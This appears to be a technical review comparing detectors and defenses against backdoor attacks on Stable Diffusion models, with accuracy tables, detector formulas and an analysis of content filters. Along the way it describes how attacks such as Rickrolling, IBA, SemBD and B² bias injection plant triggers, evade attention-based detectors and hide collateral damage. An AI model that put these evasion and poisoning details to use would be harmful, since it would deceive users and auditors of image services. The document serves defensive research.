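TNC(t) = mean squared difference between the noise predicted at step t and at step t − 1

TNC stands for temporal noise consistency, although a higher value means less consistency. With a harmless prompt, the value follows a fairly predictable course. In the attacks examined, a trigger caused the value to jump at some steps.

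The detector first needs 500 harmless prompts to learn the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the value at each step. It then flags a new prompt if the value exceeds the following threshold at any checked step:

threshold(t) = μ(t) + k(t) × σ(t)

Checking many steps makes a false alarm on a harmless prompt more likely. With 30 independent checks and k fixed at 3, about 4% of harmless prompts would exceed the threshold at one or more steps if the values were normally distributed. A higher k at every step would reduce false alarms but miss more triggers. Wang, Gu and colleagues therefore vary k from 2.5 at the step with the largest σ to 6 at the step with the smallest. For example, if σ ranges from 0.01 to 0.05, a step with σ = 0.03 is halfway between them and has a k of 4.25.

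The detector needs the predicted noise but not the model's weights, so an outside auditor could use it if the company running the model shared a log of its noise predictions. The denoiser produces these predictions anyway, so this adds little computation. But the auditor has to trust the log, and a company may refuse to share it because it could help someone copy the model.

On Stable Diffusion v1.4, the detector's accuracy was 96.2% for VillanDiffusion, 93.8% for BadT2I with a one-token trigger and 91.2% for BadT2I with a sentence trigger. It was lower for the two attacks that target single objects, at 74.9% for personalization and 74.4% for EvilEdit. Its average accuracy was 86.1%, compared with 75.1% for NaviT2I.

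These attacks do not include Rickrolling or IBA, both of which alter the text encoder and leave the denoiser clean. If the altered encoder gives the denoiser much the same embeddings as an ordinary request for the target picture would, the predicted noise might develop normally and show no jump. Testing Rickrolling would be an easy way to find out.

### SET: disturbing the attention

Li, Li and colleagues take a more active approach. SET changes the strength of the model's attention and measures how the model responds. It multiplies the raw cross-attention scores S by a factor λ before softmax turns them into weights for the values V:

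response(λ) = softmax(λS) · V

If two words have scores of 2 and 1, their weights are normally 73% and 27%. Multiplying the scores by a low factor, such as λ = 0.2, evens the weights out to 55% and 45%, while a high factor, such as λ = 10, gives the first word nearly all the weight. A backdoor changes how weight is divided among the words, so triggered and harmless prompts should react differently to changes in λ.

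The detector works in four steps:

1. It runs the first five denoising steps normally and records the responses of selected cross-attention layers.
2. It repeats them with λ set to 0.2, 0.3, 7, 10 and 20, and computes the mean squared difference from the normal response for each factor, step and layer. It also scales self-attention, which links regions of the image to each other, because this makes the differences clearer.
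3. A small neural network turns the list of differences into a point. Its training on 1,000 harmless prompts pulls their points toward a fixed center.
4. It flags a prompt whose point lies outside a sphere around that center. The training also sets the sphere's radius R.

To learn the network and the radius together, SET minimizes

R² + (1/(νN)) × Σᵢ max(0, dᵢ² − R²)

where N is the number of harmless prompts, dᵢ is the distance of prompt i from the center, and ν controls how many harmless prompts may fall outside. A small sphere reduces the first term, but every harmless prompt left outside adds to the second. The defender needs no triggered prompts for this.

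Li, Li and colleagues support the method with a theorem. For λ close to 1, the average shift in the response is approximately

Γ × (λ − 1)²

If Γ differs between harmless and triggered prompts, their average shifts differ too. But the case for SET depends on the experiments, because the theorem assumes that Γ differs without explaining why a backdoor must make it differ, and it applies only near λ = 1, whereas SET uses factors from 0.2 to 20.

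SET had the best AUC of the tested detectors on IBA, at 92.9%, but its accuracy was only 64.9%. On a balanced test, that accuracy means its detection rate was only 29.8 percentage points above its false positive rate. The high AUC suggests that a different threshold would have been more accurate. If the scores for clean and triggered prompts were normally distributed with the same spread, the best threshold would give an accuracy of about 85%. But a defender without examples of IBA would not know where to set it.

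The results also depend heavily on the settings. The default settings gave an average AUC of 95.1% across five attacks. The table shows what happened when Li, Li and colleagues changed one setting at a time.

| Change from the default | Average AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| 800 harmless training prompts | 61.8 |
| 1,200 harmless training prompts | 44.5 |
| 1,500 harmless training prompts | 70.1 |
| No scaling of self-attention | 33.8 |
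| Only factors below 1 | 34.3 |
| Only factors above 1 | 77.6 |
| All layers | 64.7 |

Adding 200 harmless prompts should not make a reliable detector worse than guessing. Li, Li and colleagues suggest that more prompts make the harmless region too wide. A wider radius alone cannot lower the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold, so the network must have learned to arrange the points differently. Identifying the default settings also seems to have required results from known attacks, so someone facing an unknown attack could just as reasonably choose 1,200 prompts as 1,000.

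### STEDF and NDDL: where and when a backdoor acts

*STEDiff*, by Pan et al., introduces STEDF and reports a detection rate of up to 99.8%. According to Li, Liu and colleagues, STEDF first checks where changes are concentrated in the model's weights, then how unevenly the backdoor acts over the denoising steps. They describe it as a way to tell backdoored models from clean ones, but they compare it with detectors that classify prompts. The 99.8% and the accuracy figures from Li, Liu and colleagues may therefore measure performance on different tasks.

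Pan et al. tested STEDF on Stable Diffusion v1.5. Its accuracy ranged from 96.2% to 99.3% on four attacks but fell to 89.3% on STEBA, an attack they developed.

NDDL, the detector that Li, Liu and colleagues released in September 2026, learns how harmless generations normally develop. At each denoising step, it summarizes the attention, the latent and the predicted noise in a short list of numbers, r(t). These numbers measure, for example, how concentrated the attention is and how much fine detail the latent contains.

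A neural network G, trained only on harmless prompts, then predicts the next summary from the current one:

predicted r(t+1) = r(t) + G(r(t), t)

The detector compares this prediction with what actually happens. It averages the squared errors over short windows, typically five steps long, and uses the highest average as the prompt's score. An average over all 50 steps could hide a brief disturbance.

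Li, Liu and colleagues show when this must work. Let η be the largest prediction error on a harmless generation at a given step, and let δ be the size of the disturbance that a backdoor adds. The error for a triggered prompt is then at least δ − η. The two groups are certain to separate if

δ − η > η, or δ > 2η

A backdoor that disturbs the generation by less than twice the normal error may still be detectable, but the proof does not guarantee that it will be detected. An attack such as IBA, which imitates normal attention, might reduce part of the disturbance below that level.

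In tests with 1,000 harmless and 1,000 triggered prompts for each attack, NDDL's accuracy was 99.0% for BadT2I, 98.5% for EvilEdit, 98.2% for Rickrolling, 98.2% for MasqLoRA (which hides a backdoor in an add-on module) and 96.8% for STEBA.

No single part of NDDL's summary was enough. On BadT2I, accuracy was 63.5% with only attention, 59.5% with only the latent and 58.7% with only the noise. Backdoor Sentinel reached over 90% on BadT2I from the predicted noise alone, so NDDL's summary of the noise probably discards useful detail.

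The two detectors also find signs of BadT2I at different stages of image generation. Backdoor Sentinel found them mostly in the first fifth, while NDDL worked best on steps 16 to 30 and worst on the first 15. The detectors use different measurements, so both findings could be right, but a defender cannot assume that one stage is best for every detector. Li, Liu and colleagues also needed triggered prompts to find the best stage, although they needed only harmless ones for the network and the threshold.

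NDDL can also look for the trigger in a flagged prompt. It replaces each token with several low-meaning words, one at a time, and checks whether the score usually drops. It identified every trigger token in 98.8% of prompts with one-token triggers and 89.2% of those with sentence triggers. With SemBD, it would have no fixed words to identify, though the search might still show which parts of the meaning matter.

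### Every detector against every attack

The table compares accuracy, the only measure included in all these comparisons. Guessing would be 50% accurate when half the prompts have triggers. A blank cell means that the researchers named in that row did not report that pair in their main comparison. Wang, Gu and colleagues' BadT2I figures are for the one-token trigger. "SD" stands for Stable Diffusion.

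| Detector | Measured by | Model | Rickrolling | VillanDiffusion | BadT2I | EvilEdit | IBA | SemBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, norm | Li, Li and colleagues | SD v1.4 | 85.7 | 67.6 | 64.4 | 42.4 | 40.1 | |
| T2IShield, norm | Chen and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 47.0 | 75.0 | 52.0 | 55.5 | 41.0 | 57.0 |
| T2IShield, norm | Wang, Gu and colleagues | SD v1.4 | | 63.7 | 51.6 | 51.0 | | |
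| T2IShield, covariance | Li, Li and colleagues | SD v1.4 | 98.4 | 86.8 | 97.0 | 49.7 | 49.2 | |
| T2IShield, covariance | Chen and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 64.5 | 78.9 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 49.5 | 48.5 |
| T2IShield, covariance | Wang, Gu and colleagues | SD v1.4 | | 72.4 | 50.9 | 49.1 | | |
| T2IShield, test not named | Li, Liu and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 85.5 | | 84.8 | 85.3 | | |
| UFID | Li, Li and colleagues | SD v1.4 | 50.1 | 99.8 | 50.1 | 51.8 | 50.0 | |
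| UFID | Chen and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 54.6 | 87.4 | 54.9 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 39.5 |
| UFID | Wang, Gu and colleagues | SD v1.4 | | 91.9 | 50.9 | 54.2 | | |
| UFID | Li, Liu and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 62.0 | | 71.5 | 62.5 | | |
| NaviT2I | Li, Li and colleagues | SD v1.4 | 88.2 | 93.2 | 93.1 | 61.2 | 52.1 | |
| NaviT2I | Chen and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 88.3 | 98.2 | 90.8 | 54.3 | 49.5 | 52.5 |
| NaviT2I | Wang, Gu and colleagues | SD v1.4 | | 93.9 | 91.4 | 63.4 | | |
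| NaviT2I | Li, Liu and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 88.0 | | 96.3 | 94.8 | | |
| Dynamic Attention Analysis, better version on IBA | Li, Li and colleagues | SD v1.4 | 94.3 | 85.5 | 98.0 | 65.0 | 48.6 | |
| Backdoor Sentinel | Wang, Gu and colleagues | SD v1.4 | | 96.2 | 93.8 | 74.4 | | |
| SET | Li, Li and colleagues | SD v1.4 | 97.9 | 96.9 | 99.3 | 65.1 | 64.9 | |
| STEDF | Li, Liu and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 96.2 | | 99.3 | 98.0 | | |
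| NDDL | Li, Liu and colleagues | SD v1.5 | 98.2 | | 99.0 | 98.5 | | |

In the table, SET has the highest accuracy on IBA, at 64.9%, and the norm test has the highest on SemBD, at 57.0%. STEDF and NDDL have the best results on EvilEdit but no entry for IBA or SemBD. IBA and its code were already public, so Li, Liu and colleagues could have included it. SET's result on IBA doesn't show how well it detects attacks by someone who knew about SET, because Zhang and colleagues designed IBA a year before SET existed.

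In the EvilEdit column, accuracy depends heavily on who runs the test. NaviT2I's accuracy was between 54.3% and 63.4% in three comparisons but 94.8% in the one by Li, Liu and colleagues. T2IShield scored between 42.4% and 55.5% elsewhere and 85.3% there. Their test was evidently much easier, so NDDL's 98.5% cannot be compared directly with SET's 65.1%. It may have been easier partly because they took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection written by real users, whereas Li, Li and colleagues and Wang, Gu and colleagues used MSCOCO captions.

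In the EvilEdit test, Li, Li and colleagues used random captions as the harmless prompts, while every triggered prompt was about a cat. A detector could therefore gain some accuracy just by reacting to mentions of cats. Harmless prompts about cats, without the word "beautiful", would make a fairer test.

NDDL may do well on IBA and SemBD, even though it wasn't tested on them. It detected Rickrolling, which works through the text encoder as IBA does, and EvilEdit, which alters the cross-attention layers as SemBD does. But neither of those older attacks hides its effect on attention, which is the most informative of NDDL's three sources when each is used alone. The code for both IBA and SemBD is public, so testing NDDL on them wouldn't require building a new attack.

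## What commercial image filters can and cannot flag

A content filter that checks finished pictures works the same way whether the trigger is a stray character, a sentence structure or a meaning, and keeping the attention maps ordinary doesn't help an attacker evade it. If an IBA or SemBD backdoor were designed to produce a pornographic picture, an output filter could still block it. But a filter flags only the kinds of content its developers chose to cover.

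### From a picture to a decision

A content filter's classifier estimates how likely an image is to show each of several kinds of content. *Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) describes three commercial services that do this.

| Service | Coverage for images | Result |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI omni-moderation | Sexual content, violence, graphic violence, self-harm | An overall yes or no, a yes or no for each category, and confidence scores |
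| Amazon Rekognition | Three levels of labels, such as explicit nudity, sexual activity, graphic violence and self-harm | The labels that apply, with confidence scores |
| Google Cloud SafeSearch | Adult, racy, violent, medical and spoof content | A likelihood for each category, from "very unlikely" to "very likely" |

Of the three services, only OpenAI's returns an overall decision. Amazon's and Google's customers have to decide which results should block a picture. Alecci and colleagues counted a picture as unsafe if Amazon returned any label, or if Google rated a relevant category "likely" or "very likely". A customer with a stricter or more lenient rule could get a different outcome from the same service for the same picture. The comparison did not include Microsoft's moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety.

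With numerical scores, the usual rule is to block a picture if

score(k) ≥ cutoff(k) for at least one category k

The scores below are invented, and the cutoff is the same for all categories.

| Picture | Sexual | Violence | Self-harm | Blocked at 0.5 | Blocked at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nude woman | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Yes | Yes |
| Woman in a swimsuit | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.01 | No | Yes |
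| Handgun on a dinner table | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.04 | No | Yes |
| Bald president in a red tie | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | No | No |

Lowering the cutoff catches the picture of the handgun but also blocks the one of the swimsuit. None of the scores measures baldness or ties, so a customer could block the picture of the president only by setting the cutoff low enough to block almost everything else.

OpenAI says its service is built on GPT-4o. Amazon and Google disclose too little for outsiders to know what kind of model they use. Open filters are easier to examine. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *UnsafeBench* that a conventional filter usually has an image encoder, such as CLIP's, and a component that classifies the resulting embedding as safe or unsafe. Q16, a widely used example, compares the embedding with two learned text embeddings, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally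 negative ones.

The safety filter supplied with Stable Diffusion is much narrower than the three commercial services. It has a list of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude", "sex" and "porn", and Qu and colleagues scored it only on sexual images. Users can't count on it to catch violence, which the commercial services all cover.

### Training images, prompts and outputs

A claim that a backdoor evades content filters can refer to any of three tests. The clean-label attack from CVPR 2026 shows how different they are. In its nudity scenario, a filter that worked perfectly would give these results:

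| Material checked | Content | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training image | A clothed woman, with faint alterations | Pass |
| Prompt with the trigger | An ordinary sentence | Pass |
| Picture from the triggered model | A nude woman | Flag |

The attack's UCR of 0 concerns only the first row.

Prompt filters and output filters are easy to confuse because a service may run both on the same request. A prompt filter looks for words or meanings that ask for something prohibited, so it misses a well-chosen trigger that seems harmless. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) studied benign prompts that produce unsafe pictures in *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models*. An output filter can still flag these pictures because it checks the image, not the prompt.

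A report that a backdoor "passes OpenAI's filter" is ambiguous, because the researcher may have submitted the prompts, the images or the training data. OpenAI's moderation service accepts both text and images, but it checks for hate and harassment only in text.

An operator who filters both prompts and images could also look for signs of a backdoor in cases where a prompt passes but its image is blocked. One such case is weak evidence, because a clean model sometimes draws an unsafe picture from an innocent prompt. If this keeps happening with prompts that share an odd character or an unusual sentence form, the operator has good reason to suspect a backdoor. This requires keeping the prompts of blocked requests, and enough users have to enter the trigger for a pattern to appear.

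### Explicit and violent pictures

An output filter is most likely to flag a backdoored model's images when the attacker's target is pornography. How likely depends on the filter's accuracy on AI-generated images, the only kind such a model produces.

Qu and colleagues tested eight classifiers on 10,146 images, about half from the web and half from Lexica, a gallery of AI-generated pictures. Three of the researchers labeled the images. The table gives F1 scores in percent for the AI-generated half. A blank cell means the classifier does not cover the category.

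| Classifier | Sexual | Violence | Shocking | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 72.7 | | | |
| NudeNet | 59.6 | | | |
| Q16 | | 61.2 | 83.6 | 33.6 |
| MultiHeaded | 81.5 | 53.3 | 78.0 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4V | 82.7 | 71.2 | 87.5 | 25.4 |

These scores are weaker than they may look, because 2,216 of the 5,086 AI-generated pictures were unsafe, and a filter that flagged every picture would therefore have an F1 score of about 61%. The share of unsafe pictures differs between categories, so this comparison is rough, but NudeNet's 59.6% is clearly poor.

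An F1 score does not reveal how many unsafe pictures a filter misses, though it does set a limit. For a given F1 score, the detection rate is lowest when the filter raises no false alarms at all:

lowest possible detection rate = F1 / (2 − F1)

Stable Diffusion's filter therefore caught at least 0.727/1.273, or about 57%, of the sexual pictures and missed at most 43%. If its precision and detection rate were equal, it missed about 27%. In the nudity scenario of the clean-label attack, 99.4% of triggered prompts produced the attacker's picture, so a 27% miss rate would let a nude picture through for roughly one triggered prompt in four. The same formula gives GPT-4V a miss rate of at most 30%.

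Filters could well perform better against such an attack than they did in the test. Qu and colleagues collected their images by searching for unsafe keywords, so even the safe ones tend to be borderline cases, and some of the unsafe ones are probably hard to judge. A plain photographic nude should be easier to flag than the average sexual picture in this collection. The false alarm rate should also be lower for ordinary requests, such as boats on a lake.

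Several filters did worse on AI-generated pictures than on real ones. The F1 score of Stable Diffusion's filter for sexual content fell from 83.3% to 72.7%, and NudeNet's fell from 65.0% to 59.6%. Qu and colleagues found that the filters often missed nudity in an artistic style and misjudged pictures arranged in a grid, both of which are common in AI galleries. The F1 score of MultiHeaded, which was trained only on unsafe pictures from text-to-image models, rose from 69.2% to 81.5%. A text-to-image service would do better with a filter trained on generated pictures, at least for nudity.

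GPT-4V, a general OpenAI model like GPT-4o, was the best overall. Its overall F1 score was 61% when Qu and colleagues only asked whether an image was safe, and 68% to 71% when they also gave it definitions of unsafe content. Classifying 1,000 images took 50 minutes and cost about $20, so a service that generates a million images a day would pay about $20,000 a day to check them. Researchers more often combine small filters, for example by flagging an image if either Q16 or NudeNet does. That pair had an F1 score of 66.5% over the categories it covers.

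Whether a filter flags a violent target depends more on how it defines its categories. One of the clean-label attack's targets is a handgun in place of tableware, which shows a weapon but no violent act. A skeleton might count as shocking, and the classifiers did well on that category, but neither OpenAI's image categories nor Google's five include one called "shocking."

Hateful images are even harder to classify. In the UnsafeBench test, over real and AI-generated images together, Q16 missed 30.6% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 16.6% of the others. GPT-4V missed 14.4% but wrongly flagged 42.5%. These rates imply that only about one in six images in this category was hateful, which lowers the F1 scores and partly explains why they are low for hate. But the miss rates do not depend on that proportion, and both classifiers missed 58 hateful images, including some with neo-Nazi or antisemitic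 symbols. OpenAI's moderation service has no hate category for images, so it may not cover hateful symbols that appear without violence or nudity.

In their July 2026 audit, Alecci and colleagues also found that simple edits can get unsafe pictures past all three commercial services, more easily for some kinds of content than for others. They tested edited versions of pictures the services had already flagged, so the audit doesn't measure how often the services miss unedited ones. In a hosted text-to-image service, the picture goes straight from the model to the filter, so nobody can edit it in between. The result would therefore matter for a backdoor only if the model itself generated pictures with similar changes.

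None of these experiments tested a commercial moderation service on a backdoored model's outputs. Alecci and colleagues took their pictures from existing collections. Qu and colleagues used pictures that ordinary users had generated, and their eight classifiers did not include the services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The closest substitute is GPT-4V, which is an older general model, not a moderation product. It is reasonable to expect a commercial filter to catch most explicit outputs, but only based on how filters perform on other pictures.

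### Pictures with nothing to prohibit

A content filter should pass most of the targets in researchers' demonstrations, such as Rick Astley, a zebra or an astronaut on a horse. Passing them is not evasion, because flagging such ordinary images would be an error.

Some harmless-looking targets would still serve an attacker's purpose. For example, an attacker could advertise with the logos that Jang taught a model to add. *Backdooring Bias (B²) into Stable Diffusion Models* (Naseh, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that could spread propaganda or stereotypes. The trigger is a pair of everyday words. When both appear in a prompt, the model draws what the user asked for but adds a feature the prompt didn't specify, such as a person's age or clothing. Ordinary users are likely to activate the backdoor without knowing it, as the attacker intends.

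The figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Backdooring Bias into Text-to-Image Models* (2024). The bias rate is the share of pictures that show the attacker's feature, out of 6,000 pictures from 300 prompts containing both trigger words.

| Trigger words | Added feature | Model | Bias rate, clean (%) | Bias rate, backdoored (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| president, writing | Bald, with a red tie | SDXL | 12.0 | 64.6 |
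| Chinese, eating | Old person | SDXL | 43.9 | 68.8 |
| professor, cinematic | Woman | SDXL | 8.6 | 68.5 |
| president, writing | Yellow wall | SD v2 | 13.5 | 50.2 |
| doctor, reading | Dark skin | SD v2 | 18.2 | 80.8 |
| Einstein, writing | Top hat | SD v2 | 6.9 | 47.4 |

The abstract of that version gives the increase as four to eight times, but the figures in the table range from 1.6 times for the old person to 8 times for the female professor. The vision-language model that counted the features agreed with human judges on 97.6% of pictures for skin color and 90.4% for the top hat, so the bias rates are fairly reliable.

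No content filter threshold would help here, and a provider could not sensibly add a category for the attacker's feature. A filter that blocked dark-skinned doctors would be discriminatory and would also block 18.2% of the clean model's pictures for the same prompts.

GPT-4V had an F1 score of 90.9% for AI-generated political pictures in UnsafeBench. A filter for political content could block all pictures of a president, but it probably could not tell which ones a backdoor had altered, because a user who asks for a president writing a letter gets a picture of a president from a clean model too.

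### How detectable the B² pictures are

Naseh and colleagues first checked whether the images still match their prompts, because a user or an automatic check might notice a mismatch. For prompts with both trigger words, the average CLIP similarity, multiplied by 100, differed by 0.1 or less between the clean and backdoored models in every row of the table. The images can still match because the backdoor adds details, such as a red tie, that the prompt neither mentions nor rules out.

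The training images also match their captions well. The poisoned and clean image-caption pairs had an average CLIP similarity of 0.33, and about 78% exceeded 0.3, the cutoff used for the LAION-400M dataset. The attacker can withhold the rest, so a developer who applies the same cutoff would remove none of the attacker's pairs.

Whether people notice the bias is less certain. Naseh and colleagues argue that users care mainly about getting what they asked for and tend to overlook the rest, and that a bias rate well below 100% makes the pattern less obvious. This is plausible, but their human judges were looking for the feature, so their results don't show whether ordinary users would become suspicious. For some prompts the bias rate reached 100%, and someone who generated a dozen pictures from one of these could well notice that all the doctors looked alike.

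The researchers then tried to detect the bias from the model's latents. For each of two biases, skin color and the top hat, they ran 200 prompts through a clean and a backdoored copy of Stable Diffusion v2. Half the prompts contained both trigger words, and half contained only the noun. They then sorted the latents into two clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm. If the backdoor changes the pictures noticeably, the latents from prompts with both words should collect in one cluster.

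| Bias | Backdoored, cluster 1 (%) | Backdoored, cluster 2 (%) | Clean, cluster 1 (%) | Clean, cluster 2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin color | 28.1 | 70.2 | 42.6 | 58.7 |
| Top hat | 16.9 | 53.8 | 39.2 | 37.9 |

The gap between the clusters is larger in the backdoored models (42 and 37 percentage points) than in the clean ones (16 and 1), which Naseh and colleagues take as a sign of the bias. It is unclear what the numbers measure, though. They are supposed to show how the triggered prompts are distributed over the two clusters, but then each pair should add up to 100%, and the top-hat pairs add up to 71% and 77%. The numbers could instead be the share of each cluster that consists of triggered prompts. Half of all the prompts had both words, so at least one cluster's share would then have to be 50% or more. That is true of three of the four pairs, but in the clean top-hat model both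 shares are below 50%. At least one figure is probably wrong, so the test is weak evidence even for the two biases it covers.

It also assumes that the defender knows the trigger words. Naseh and colleagues acknowledge this and call the realistic case, in which the defender knows neither the trigger nor the bias, an open problem. In the published version, they again stress that biased images are hard to detect without knowing the bias in advance.

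A backdoor is easy to detect if the auditor knows the trigger. Suppose an auditor who suspects the doctor backdoor generates ten pictures from different prompts containing both trigger words, and flags the model if at least five show a dark-skinned doctor. With the bias rates in the table, and treating the pictures as independent, the auditor would catch the backdoored model more than 99% of the time and wrongly flag a clean one about 2% of the time. An auditor who didn't know the trigger and had to try 1,000 nouns with 1,000 verbs or adjectives, at ten pictures for each pair, would need ten million pictures and would still have to guess which feature to count.

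The attack also changes images when only part of the trigger is present, which could help an auditor. For prompts with "professor" but not "cinematic", the share of women rose from 14.7% to 59.7%, and "doctor" alone raised the share of dark-skinned people from 16.6% to 33.9%. Researchers who study bias in image models already test prompts about occupations, so they might see such a shift without knowing that a backdoor exists. But they might misread it, and a developer could easily mistake the increase in women professors for an improvement, because 60% looks more balanced than 15%.

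*Implicit Bias Injection Attacks against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a bias that appears in different ways depending on the prompt, so an auditor would have no fixed visual feature, such as a tie or hat, to count. *AutoDebias* (2026) uses a vision-language model to look for biases in generated pictures. Its tests include several biases close to those in B², such as the bald president and the dark-skinned doctor. Unlike a content filter, which looks for prohibited material, such a tool looks for what the pictures have in common beyond the prompt.

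### Users without a filter

All of this assumes that someone runs a filter. A company that hosts a model can check every image before the customer receives it, and a backdoor in the model's weights cannot turn off the filter because the filter is separate from the model.

A person who runs a downloaded model on their own computer may have no filter. Stable Diffusion's safety filter is a separate program that checks the finished picture, so either the user or an attacker who distributes a backdoored copy can leave it out. Explicit target images, which a hosted service has a fair chance of blocking, would then reach the user every time the backdoor worked.

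A company that builds a product on a downloaded model can add a filter such as OpenAI's moderation service, which is free within its usage limits but requires the company to send its customers' pictures to OpenAI. The filter would protect customers from many sexual or violent pictures, but it would not stop a model with the B² backdoor from drawing presidents in red ties.

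## Whether a model can be checked or repaired without knowing the trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually knows neither the trigger nor the picture it produces. Prompt-time detectors such as Backdoor Sentinel can't detect the backdoor until someone enters the trigger. STEDF is one of the few methods that examine the model itself, partly by looking at where the weights have changed. Otherwise, the user can check whether images from ordinary prompts have been damaged, rewrite each prompt so that any trigger probably disappears, or retrain the model in the hope of removing the backdoor.

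### Damage to related prompts

An attacker has to change weights that the model also uses for other prompts, so a backdoor can also affect images generated from prompts that don't contain the trigger. In their study of benign prompts, Wu, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion v2 so that "a photo of a cat" produced a hateful meme, then prompted the model for a dog, a truck and an airplane. When they used 20 poisoned samples and an antisemitic caricature as the target, all three prompts also produced pictures that resembled the caricature.

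The damage was worse for concepts closer to the trigger. To measure closeness, Wu and colleagues had the clean model draw 100 pictures of each concept and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs:

similarity(cat, dog) = (1/100²) × Σᵢ Σⱼ cos(cat picture i, dog picture j)

Damage spread more between concepts whose pictures were more alike. Even the truck, the concept least like a cat, had a similarity of 60% to it, which may explain why it was damaged too.

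A user can look for such damage without knowing where it is, for example by measuring the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), where lower is better. On 2,000 MSCOCO captions, the clean model had an FID of 40.4 and the model with the caricature had 91.9. In one case, FID rose from 46.8 with 5 poisoned samples to 160.3 with 50. Anyone who has the original model can make the same comparison, but a high FID is only a reason to look more closely, because a harmless model fine-tuned on cartoons would also do badly on captions of photographs.

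A careful attacker can hide most of the damage. When Wu and colleagues protected the prompt about dogs in a stealthier version of the attack, images of trucks and airplanes also recovered and FID fell to 49.4, but the prompt about cats still produced the caricature. When they also chose triggers that already resembled the target, such as "cartoon frog" for a frog meme, FID stayed within about 1.5 points of the clean model for all four memes they tested, a difference that ordinary fine-tuning could easily cause.

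Another weakness of these attacks is that the trigger is an everyday request. "An image of a cat" triggered the meme as well as "a photo of a cat" did, so a user who generated a picture for each of a thousand common nouns would probably come across it. A person would have to look at the pictures, though, because automatic filters are unreliable on memes. Stable Diffusion's own safety filter passes the frog meme, and another classifier that is over 90% accurate on unsafe pictures in general is only 44% accurate on hateful memes.

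### Drift in the text encoder

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, look for damage at an earlier stage, in the text encoder's embeddings. They used the Rickrolling attack to link a trigger to black-and-white photography. The altered model then drew a color picture for the trigger-free prompt "a black and white photo of a cat", which showed that the attack had damaged the style it was supposed to produce.

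Their measure, the semantic drift score, compares the embeddings of the same prompt x in a clean encoder and a suspicious one:

SDS(x) = 1 − cos(f_clean(x), f_suspect(x))

The score is 0 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. Chen and Zhu computed it for 120 prompts related to the attacker's target, such as requests for a grayscale photo, and for 120 neutral prompts, all without the trigger.

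| Attacker's target | Average drift of related prompts, relative to neutral ones |
|---|---|
| Black-and-white style | 9.43 times |
| Blurred style | 3.17 times |
| Dog | 1.50 times |

Chen and Zhu also checked whether the drift affects the pictures by comparing the CLIP similarity between prompt and picture in the two models. For the black-and-white target, similarity fell significantly more for related prompts than for neutral ones (p < 0.001), with drops of up to 0.10 from a normal value of about 0.30. For the dog target, the difference was not significant (p = 0.83). They argue that some dog prompts still fail badly, but their figures barely support this. Similarity fell by at least 0.026 in the worst 5% of related prompts and 0.023 in the worst 5% of neutral ones, and in the worst 1% the neutral prompts did slightly worse.

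Their explanation for the pattern starts from the drift itself, Δf(x) = f_suspect(x) − f_clean(x). Near the target concept x₀, a small change δ in the prompt gives

Δf(x₀ + δ) ≈ Δf(x₀) + J·δ

where the matrix J records how quickly the drift changes as the prompt moves away from x₀. The attacker trains the encoder to pull triggered prompts toward the target, which itself stays almost in place. The first term is therefore small, and the damage appears mostly in the second, among the target's neighbors. To test this, Chen and Zhu took groups of similar prompts and measured how much the drift varied within each group, relative to how far apart the clean encoder places the prompts:

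g(x₀) = average over neighbors xᵢ of ‖Δf(xᵢ) − Δf(x₀)‖ / ‖f_clean(xᵢ) − f_clean(x₀)‖

This ratio was higher near the target than elsewhere, and most of the variation lay along a few directions. A backdoor of this kind should therefore appear as a cluster of related prompts that have shifted similarly, rather than as random noise across the whole vocabulary.

A general test can easily miss such a patch. If 1% of the test prompts lose 0.10 in CLIP similarity and the rest lose nothing, the average falls by only 0.001. Struppek and colleagues reported a seemingly harmless drop from about 0.30 to 0.28 for Rickrolling.

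Chen and Zhu knew the target when they chose their prompts, but a user would not. Embeddings take very little computation, so a user could still score tens of thousands of phrases and examine those whose embeddings moved most. Harmless fine-tuning can also cause local drift. For example, further training on old photographs would probably shift the embeddings of the same words about black-and-white pictures.

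The score also requires a clean copy of the encoder, and a user who has one can more simply compare the two encoders directly. If they are identical, the suspicious one has no backdoor. If they differ, the user can replace the suspicious encoder with the clean one, which removes a backdoor such as Rickrolling along with anything useful the encoder learned during fine-tuning. The drift score is therefore mainly useful to someone who wants to keep a fine-tuned encoder.

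The drift score misses entire classes of backdoor. A version of the personalization attack that alters only the embedding of a placeholder word barely changed the match between ordinary prompts and pictures. Chen and Zhu did not test backdoors in the denoiser, such as BadT2I and EvilEdit, but these leave the text encoder unchanged, so the drift score would be 0 for every prompt, even one with the trigger.

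### Rewriting every prompt

A user can also alter every prompt in case it contains a trigger. Textual perturbation, the method in *Defending Text-to-image Diffusion Models*, replaces look-alike foreign characters with Latin ones, swaps some words for synonyms or translations, and then makes small random changes to the spelling. Success rates in the table are percentages.

| Attack and trigger | Success before | Success after | FID before | FID after |
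|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, two look-alike letters | 100 | 0 | 41.4 | 31.3 |
| VillanDiffusion, "latte coffee" | 99 | 28 | 28.9 | 22.7 |
| VillanDiffusion, "mignneko" | 100 | 30 | 38.7 | 26.1 |
| Personalization, "beautiful car" | 100 | 0 | 38.0 | 31.1 |
| Personalization, a V in brackets | 100 | 0 | 41.9 | 31.1 |

The improvement in FID is odd, since misspelling a prompt should not make the pictures better. FID measures whether the pictures as a group look like real ones, not whether each matches its caption. The researchers computed it from 3,000 captions of faces, and a garbled caption can still produce a realistic face that doesn't match what the user described.

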